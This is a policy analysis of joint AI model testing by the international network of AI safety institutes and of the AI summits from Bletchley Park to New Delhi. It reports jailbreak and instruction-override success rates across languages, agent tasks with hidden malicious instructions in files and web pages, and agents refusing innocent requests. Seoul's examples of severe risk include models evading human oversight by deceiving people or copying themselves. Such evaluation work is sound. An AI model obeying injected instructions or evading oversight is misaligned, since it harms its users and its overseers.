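In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran three public tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B: primary-school mathematics problems (GSM8K), reading questions that sometimes have no answer (SQuAD2.0), and general knowledge questions in 14 languages (MMMLU). The first two were already too easy for good models. That didn't matter much because, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the aim was to learn how to test together.

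| Institute | Mathematics (%) | Reading (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

Singapore and the United States gave the model the same mathematics problems and the same eight worked examples, yet their first scores were 6.5 points apart. The teams compared their code, read the model's answers and found that their programs extracted the final answer differently and set different limits on answer length. For example, a program would mark a correct answer of 1,250 dollars wrong if it cut the model off before the last line or didn't recognise a number with a comma in it.

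GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems. If Singapore used all of them, the correction turned about 83 wrong answers into right ones. The margins of error in the table are about what chance alone would produce over that many questions, so they don't cover software mistakes and would not have revealed this one.

The reading scores differ because the institutes deliberately prompted the model in different ways. The American team told it to reason step by step and refined the instructions for this test. The British and Singaporean teams both gave basic instructions, but only Singapore included examples, four in total. Each score is correct for its set-up, but if a law had set a limit at 80%, the model would have exceeded it in the American test and not in the British one.

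Only the American institute ran the 14-language test. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The test itself may have caused some of that gap, because its worked examples were in English even when the questions were not.

### The second exercise: safeguards in ten languages

The next exercise, in February 2025, had one strand on language and another on cybersecurity. Nine members, all but the United States, signed the language report. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

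A full set had 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The members translated over 6,000 prompts in all. A third model rated each answer as acceptable or not, and then people who knew the language did the same. The human rating counted when the two differed.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The report does not identify which model was which. Most languages did slightly worse than English, by up to 10–15%. Jailbreaks were the weakest area. In Japan's own run against one of the models, attacks designed to override its instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. However, English did worse than several other languages on privacy.

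The automatic judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. The disagreement rate was above 5% in six of the ten languages. Most often, they disagreed when an answer opened with a warning but then gave the harmful advice, and the judge accepted it because of the warning.

These rates understate the problem. Japan's team published a breakdown for 800 of its answers. People found 111 of them unacceptable, and the automatic judge missed 59 of those, though it never rejected an answer that people had accepted. The team thought the judge showed promise for screening, which seems generous, because a judge that misses more than half of the unacceptable answers can't save people much reading.

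Human markers disagreed as well. When a model described ways to disable copyright protection, the French marker thought the answer gave usable instructions and the English marker did not. Canada's team noted that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's poems no longer tested anything under Canadian law, since his copyright there expired in 2016. In Telugu, many answers counted as harmless only because they were irrelevant to the question. Only one person scored the Telugu answers, and the main results for every language came from one run, so small differences between languages are unreliable.

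### The third exercise: agents

In July 2025 the network published its largest exercise, on AI agents. The United States did not take part. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two strands. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the one on hacking.

For the first strand, Singapore ran two unnamed models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The languages this time included Hindi but not Cantonese or Malay. The agents could use simulated tools, such as an email program or a bank account. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were innocent but required the agent to read a file or web page that contained a hidden malicious instruction. A third group was vague or risky, such as a request to send private data when several contacts had the same name.

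The larger model passed an average of about 46% of the tasks and the smaller one about 23%. A pass required more than behaving safely, so these figures are less alarming than they look next to those from the chatbot exercise. An agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or couldn't work the tools, and in English about 30% of the innocent tasks failed during execution. The overall pass rate therefore doesn't distinguish unsafe actions from incompetence. France's team recommended reporting each kind of task separately.

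Incompetence can also make a model look safer. On innocent tasks, including those with a hidden attack, both models did better in Farsi than in English. Canada's researchers found that the agents often began harmful tasks in Farsi but failed to finish them. The researchers expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

The network now used two automatic judges and kept their verdicts off the main marking sheet so they would not influence the human markers. One judge disagreed with the human markers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Both did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin they were stricter than the human marker.

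In the hacking strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on 119 public challenges, with ten attempts at each. They changed one setting at a time to see what affected the success rate. The choice of challenge set mattered most. Doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference, but that result would be a poor guide to the much stronger models of late 2026. Faults in the test environment appeared in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one challenge, the instructions gave the wrong file name, which directly caused four of the ten attempts to fail.

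The report's summary misstates one of its detailed results. In the detailed results, a setting that makes answers more random hurts Model E and hardly affects Model F, but the summary reverses the two models. Readers can catch this mistake because the network published the details.

### The network in 2026

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) looked for later joint exercises published by the network and found none. AISI and CAISI's test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 involved no other members.

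The network met in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first guide to good practice, mainly for independent evaluators. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, draw out a model's full ability and keep records. Members also published separate advice. France's institute, for example, suggested that evaluators with few resources first work out which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. The network plans more guidance on agents.

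Written guidance was a sensible next step, since the joint exercises had shown that small choices can easily change a score. But it can't replace joint tests. The three institutes in the first trial found the problem with the mathematics scores only because they had all run the same test.

### What members gain from testing together

The clearest benefit of joint testing is language coverage. No single institute is likely to employ people who can judge answers in ten languages, but in the joint exercises each had to cover only one to three. A safeguard that works in English but fails in Japanese is a weakness in every country, because an attacker anywhere can type in Japanese or use a translation program.

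Members also save money by sharing tasks, software and translations. South Korea and France could test extra models in the agent exercise without first building a set of tasks. Kenya's ten new tasks covered fraud, phishing and impersonation, and were based partly on M-Pesa, a mobile payment service widely used there. Other members adapted them, and the Hindi version replaced M-Pesa with an Indian service.

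### What has kept the network from doing more

The joint exercises used mostly public tests and open-weight models, which the network could share freely but which reveal little about the most dangerous abilities. In 2026 Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except for data on cyberattacks and on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. A government that knows how a particular attack works may tell one ally but is unlikely to tell nine other members at once.

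None of the three reports describes a test of an unreleased model. The network has no access agreements with developers, so each member relies on its own relations with them. Members' access to models is very unequal, and even AISI temporarily lost some of its access in September 2026. A member that shared an unreleased model with the others would break the developer's trust and perhaps its own contract.

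Adan and colleagues examined what all ten members did in the three exercises and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya progressed from scoring answers to designing tasks, but Singapore ran those tasks and scored them with its own instruments. Kenya has a permanent team with a multi-year mandate but, on the public record, no computing capacity of its own. The automatic judges were least reliable in languages such as Kiswahili, so their errors were most likely where the people best placed to notice them had the least control over the scoring.

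Adan and colleagues want each participant to have direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the exercise and be free to publish. They accept that the documents don't show whether Kenya or Canada wanted a larger role. Letting one institute run everything also makes technical sense, because it avoids the accidental differences that spoiled the first mathematics scores. A reasonable compromise would be for the lead to run the full test and each participant to rerun a sample in its own language. This would give participants experience and provide a check on the lead's work. Australia and Japan did something like this in the second exercise.

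### Should governments accept one another's results?

Under mutual recognition, a government would accept another country's test result instead of repeating the test. Many countries already accept checks on ordinary products by approved laboratories abroad. For AI models, mutual recognition would save developers time and spare smaller countries the cost of a full testing staff.

The network isn't ready for this in general. Its members' reading scores for the same model differed by more than nine points, and their markers disagreed about which answers were harmful. The EU would also need evidence that stood up to a legal challenge, because it can withdraw a model or fine its developer. A summary from a foreign institute that won't disclose its method probably wouldn't be enough.

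Governments could start by recognising each other's well-documented findings of successful attacks. If AISI records a model breaking into a simulated network, Australia has little reason to demand a repeat, provided it can inspect the record and rule out a fault in the simulation. A failed attack is weaker evidence, so governments could still run their own tests before relying on a reassuring result. They should also recognise measurements separately from political judgements.

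A common testing body would go further. Developers could make one agreement instead of ten, and small countries would have a say in tests they could not afford alone. But governments would have to trust it with secrets they don't share now, and its mistakes would affect every member. It would also need American consent, which Trump's opposition to global regulation makes unlikely.

### The Bank of England governor's call

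On 26 November 2026, after the Bank of England published its financial stability report, its governor, Andrew Bailey, called for international action to improve the testing of AI models before and after release. He said other countries needed to join in because AI doesn't stop at borders, according to Reuters' *Bailey, gouverneur de la Banque d'Angleterre, appelle à une initiative internationale*.

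He had made much the same argument since the summer. In a July open letter, quoted in Investment International's *Bank of England governor rebuffs cybersecurity aspersions but calls for international alignment*, he wrote that "no country can seal itself off from these risks". Formosa Deportiva's *Cooperación global necesaria para abordar las amenazas de la IA* reports that he also told the Guardian the United States could not strengthen its defences alone because the system was so interconnected. This is a good argument to use with the White House, since American banks would also suffer if an attack stopped payments in London.

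Bailey wants testing to come before regulation. In September he wrote that formal rules "may well emerge" over time but were not "the right place to start", as quoted in The National's *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (2026). That makes his proposal easier for Washington to accept, but it leaves open what would happen if a model did badly in the tests.

The governor of the Bank of England intends to press for more testing and for access to the leading companies' models, according to Lebanon24's *مثل تربية الأطفال... رئيس بنك إنكلترا يدعو إلى وضع حدود للذكاء الاصطناعي*, which reports on an interview he gave to Politico. He can promote the idea through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 and through the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, which he chairs.

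Unlike the network, the G20 includes China and India. Their participation would help establish common testing methods, but it would make members even less willing to share secret findings. The Financial Stability Board seems a better place to start because its subject is narrower. Central banks could agree on the failures that worry them most, such as an agent disrupting a payment system, and turn them into tasks on a simulated bank. The institutes that already have early access to models could run those tasks and send a summary to supervisors, who could then tell banks what to fix. No developer would have to send its model to 20 governments, but the plan would still fail if the White House again asked American companies to withhold their models from AISI.

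## The summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi and what they changed

The network of institutes came out of a summit, and Bailey hopes to use another summit to improve testing. Governments held four large summits on AI between November 2023 and February 2026. These produced voluntary promises, a shared scientific report and the network, but gave no government a legal power to test a model. Some summits produced several texts, which are easy to confuse.

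| Summit | Text | Who agreed to it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including China, and the EU |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Statement on safety testing | Ten countries, the EU and leading AI companies |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies, later 20 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Statement of Intent on safety science | Ten countries and the EU |
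| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU |
| Paris, February 2025 | Declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries and regional blocs, without Britain or the United States |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | More than 80 countries and international organisations |

### Bletchley Park: a declaration and a separate plan for testing

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) states that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing. The signatories said they would work on evaluation methods and build their own expertise, but they did not ask to see models before release. The general wording probably made it easier for China to sign.

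On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, agreed a separate statement that the British government published as *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023). The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The group accepted that frontier models should be tested for dangerous abilities before and after release, and that governments had a growing role in ensuring that outside tests took place. Governments also planned to share results with countries where a model would be used, if they could do so safely.

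The participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests, but no company committed to giving a specific institute a specific model by a specific date. This wording is weaker than the promise of early government access that people often describe, though some companies may have promised more in private.

The statement also made each government responsible for outside tests of models "developed within their countries", which gives the United States primary responsibility for most frontier models. The White House's request in September 2026 that developers withhold models from AISI went against the spirit of Bletchley, but it's hard to find a sentence in the statement that the request violated. Britain could have cited a clause preserving each government's responsibility to protect its citizens from models used in its territory, but that clause doesn't give anyone access to a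 model either.

### Seoul: companies write their own limits

Before the Bletchley summit, Britain had asked frontier developers to publish their safety policies, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). At Seoul, 16 companies went further by agreeing that each would publish a safety framework, describing how it would manage severe risks, before the Paris summit. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the text of the agreement, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

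A company had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and say what it would do if a model reached one. If safeguards could not keep the risk below the thresholds, the company would not develop or release the model. This was a strong promise, but the company would choose the thresholds and judge whether its own model had crossed them.

The commitments gave governments only a small role. Companies would take advice on thresholds from their "home governments", meaning those of the countries where they were headquartered, "as appropriate". They would consider outside test results, also when appropriate, and explain how, "if at all", outsiders helped to assess their models. An American company could therefore keep every commitment without ever letting AISI test a model.

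The governments agreed two texts of their own. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), ten countries and the EU said they wanted to build an international network and suggested that its members might create tests together and share information about models. The same group had backed the testing statement at Bletchley.

Ministers from a larger group of countries agreed to develop proposals for shared risk thresholds and discuss them before the Paris summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They had already agreed on two examples of abilities that could pose severe risks: meaningfully helping a non-state group seeking chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself. China took part in the discussions but did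 not sign.

By December 2026 governments still had no common threshold. The NSA's is classified, the EU's starts from the computing power used in training, and each developer has its own. Ministers had promised only to develop proposals, so they hadn't strictly broken their promise. But a shared threshold would have done more for state testing than anything else on the Seoul agenda, because without one, two institutes can run the same test and still disagree about whether the result should delay a launch.

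### Paris: investment, and two refusals

France called its event the AI Action Summit. Britain had invited about 100 people to Bletchley Park, whereas Paris drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS. President Macron wanted to attract money to French AI and announced commitments of more than €109 billion. Companies and investors had already pledged €150 billion for AI in Europe, and the European Commission said it would add €50 billion.

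The final declaration covered access to AI, jobs, energy use and the environment. It used the words "safe" and "trustworthy", but CSIS found few concrete actions in it and thought AI safety had largely disappeared from the official documents. The Paris summit didn't produce the shared thresholds that ministers had planned to discuss beforehand.

Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration. A British spokesperson said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not address harder questions of national security. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, diversity and the environment. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, JD Vance, the American vice-president, warned in Paris that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

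Britain's explanation convinced few people outside government. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was hard to find anything in the declaration that Britain could disagree with. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact thought the refusal put Britain's reputation for safe AI at risk. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggested more charitably that Britain might be defending the legacy of Bletchley against a vague text. Downing Street denied following the Trump administration. Britain renamed AISI later that month to stress security and kept testing, which was at least consistent with its stated objection.

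The refusals had little direct effect on testing because the declaration contained no plan for it. It was more serious that the American government no longer supported the summits' original purpose, and even the US AI Safety Institute did not attend the Paris summit.

### New Delhi: a broader declaration

India named the fourth meeting the AI Impact Summit. The United States, Britain and China all endorsed its non-binding declaration, which called for secure and trustworthy AI. A group of developers also made voluntary commitments, including one to improve the evaluation of models in different languages and cultural settings.

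That commitment addresses a weakness seen in the network's joint safeguard tests, in which one person supplied by Canada marked all the Telugu answers, although most Telugu speakers live in India. India could help a good deal, but it had not joined the network by the end of 2026.

The network did its technical work alongside the New Delhi summit rather than as part of it. On 12 February, shortly before leaders met, the AI Security Institute published a post on what members agreed about evaluation and which questions remained open. The summit did not give members' testers any new right to see a model before release.

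### Which companies gave early access

Companies were slow to act on Bletchley. In late April 2024 Politico reported that three of four major developers that had agreed to let AISI test their models before release had not yet done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). AISI had said in February that it had begun such tests. Both claims could be true if it was working with only one of the four. Asked whether voluntary promises were enough, the British government replied that the new Seoul agreements "speak for themselves", which didn't address whether companies were giving AISI access.

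The record improved later that year, when Anthropic and OpenAI gave unreleased models to both AISI and its American counterpart. By October 2026 AISI was also testing Google's Gemini. Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026, two and a half years after they backed the Bletchley statement. The British government says AISI has access agreements with "major frontier developers", but it is unclear whether these include Meta and Mistral.

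The Bletchley summit probably helped AISI get its first meetings. But Anthropic and OpenAI kept giving it access to their models long after the summits had turned to other subjects, so the companies' own interests seem to explain the continued access better than anything they agreed at Bletchley.

### Which companies published safety frameworks

The Seoul promise was easier to check because it had a deadline and required a public document. Nine days after the Paris summit opened, The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, reported that most of the 16 original signatories had not fully kept theirs, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI. Many companies had published something by then, but CSIS noted that none of them presented its framework in Paris, where they showed new products instead.

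*Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the independent evaluator METR, shows that 12 companies had published frameworks by December 2025, including ten of the original 16 signatories. Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework limited to AI that runs on devices.

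The missing documents matter more for Zhipu AI, now known as Z.ai, than for Mistral. Mistral signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires it to give a framework to the AI Office, so it may have written one that the public can't see. Z.ai develops GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that came within months of the American frontier in hacking. A published threshold would have been especially useful for that model, because Z.ai can't recall the weights if it later decides that the risk was too high.

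### How the frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 published documents for SaferAI. It used 65 weighted criteria, most adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A criterion scored 0% if the company did not mention it and 100% if it was met to the highest standard. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will".

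| Company | Overall | Setting limits and measuring risk | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 24% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 22% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 11% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 17% |
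| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% |

The middle column matters most for the Seoul promise, which was mainly about thresholds. No company reached 30% in it. The researchers found that companies relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Several also judged risk relative to their competitors, so if one company lowered its standards, the others could follow without breaking their own rules.

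These low scores measure companies' frameworks rather than their conduct. A company could score well by making detailed promises and ignoring them, and a careful company would score badly if its framework were vague. The benchmark is also deliberately demanding. To estimate what was already practical, Stelling and colleagues considered a hypothetical company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would have scored 51%, almost three times the median of 18%. That gap is a fairer criticism of the industry than a comparison with nuclear power, because each of those practices already appears in some company's framework.

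The rankings are less reliable than the general finding. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which came third. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. Anthropic has also since replaced the version of its framework that the researchers graded.

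xAI shows how little a framework can mean in practice. Its draft contained specific thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. By then it had released Grok 4, whose hacking results exceeded the thresholds in the draft. xAI had also promised to share evaluation results, yet it released that model without the usual safety document.

Governments have since attached some legal consequences to these documents. Besides the EU's code, California's SB-53 law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and fines them up to $1 million each time they violate it. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague, since a vague promise is harder to break. Lawmakers would do better to specify what a framework must contain at a minimum, including thresholds that an outsider could check.

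### Did the summits create the institutes?

Britain's institute existed before the Bletchley summit as the Frontier AI Taskforce. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government presented the new body as Britain's contribution to the testing plan that leaders and companies had just agreed. The summit gave ministers a reason and a deadline to make the Taskforce permanent, but they might well have kept it anyway.

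The American institute grew out of President Biden's executive order, and the EU's AI Office enforces a law that Europeans had been negotiating for years. Japan and Singapore also set up institutes between the Bletchley and Seoul summits, according to the Atlantic Council. Attending Bletchley probably encouraged them, though both governments have their own reasons to study AI. In their declaration, published by the UK government, the leaders at Seoul supported "existing and ongoing efforts" to create institutes and did not claim to have started them.

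The network is a better example of a summit's effect. Governments set out their ambition to create it in the Seoul statement in May 2024, and its members launched it that November. Britain and the United States had already agreed in April to test models together, so some cooperation would have happened without the summit. It's much less likely that Kenya, South Korea and France would have run the same tests.

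### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley the countries also agreed to support an independent "State of the Science" report on what frontier models can do and what risks they pose (UK government, *AI Safety Summit 2023*, 2023). It became the International AI Safety Report, with Yoshua Bengio as chair and AISI as coordinator. An interim version came out four days before the Seoul summit, and the first full edition came out about a week before the Paris summit. A new edition followed in 2026.

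The report reviews research and testing done by others. It includes no model testing of its own, doesn't recommend one policy, and records where experts disagree, so governments with very different policies can use it. A small country with no institute, for instance, can check how good the evidence is that models help novices with biology without relying on a developer's account. At Seoul, the governments in the smaller group said they would use such assessments to guide their policies and bring them closer together.

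The report has continued even though the summits changed subject, perhaps because it commits nobody to anything. Its main weakness is that it is slow to update. The 2026 edition appeared before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, so a minister who relied on it that summer would have had an outdated picture of AI hacking ability. The report also depends on what testers publish. When the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, every other government had less evidence to use, as did the American public. Short updates after important test results would help keep the report current, but only the testers' own governments can make sure the results are published.

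### Do summits build norms or dilute them?

Supporters of the summits can point to lasting results. Before Bletchley, few governments had anyone who could test a frontier model. Within two years, several institutes were running joint tests, a dozen companies had written down how they would handle severe risks, and legislators had begun to put those documents into law. Commitments can be useful even when companies break them, because they allowed METR and SaferAI to show which companies fell short.

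Critics reply that each summit asked for less on safety and brought in more people with other priorities. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, urged countries not to sign the Paris declaration, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Some European officials told CSIS they were considering calling for an end to the summits, since other international bodies already dealt with AI. Companies may also get good publicity for promises they don't keep, and ministers may treat the promises as a reason not to legislate.

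Critics of the declarations after Seoul are mostly right, but the number of countries is only part of the problem. A summit about AI in general has to cover jobs, energy and access, which most of the attending governments care about more than cyber ranges. The lasting results came from smaller groups or from tasks with a clear product and a deadline, such as the frameworks due by the Paris summit. Diplomats could keep the large meetings for subjects that concern every country and let the governments that test models agree their own rules separately, as they did at Bletchley.

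### The road to Manchester

Switzerland is due to host the next summit in the series, in Geneva in 2027. Britain is putting more effort into the G20. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted to negotiate a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency, for leaders to ratify at the Manchester summit in November 2027, according to Associated Press. "Humans have to remain in control of this technology," he said. Cyprus Mail reported that he also wants elected governments to shape AI's future, and has conceded that the existing approach may not always be enough as models improve.

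Four days later, King Charles launched the Dumfries House Principles, ten guidelines developed with Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others. The guidelines are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

Burnham has a year, and it helps that China and the United States both belong to the G20 and have both said publicly that humans should keep control of AI in military decisions. He could probably get them to sign a sentence about human control. Getting them to agree on tests would be much harder, because Trump is hostile to global regulation and each government is secretive about what its testers know.

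A broad declaration would therefore change little for AISI or CAISI. Britain could seek a second, narrower agreement at the same meeting, among the countries with testing bodies and the companies that build the models. That agreement should include the guarantees of testing time that the Bletchley statement lacked, and a duty to warn the other signatories about dangerous results. If the United States refused to sign, Britain would at least know before the next important model arrived that it could not count on getting access to it.
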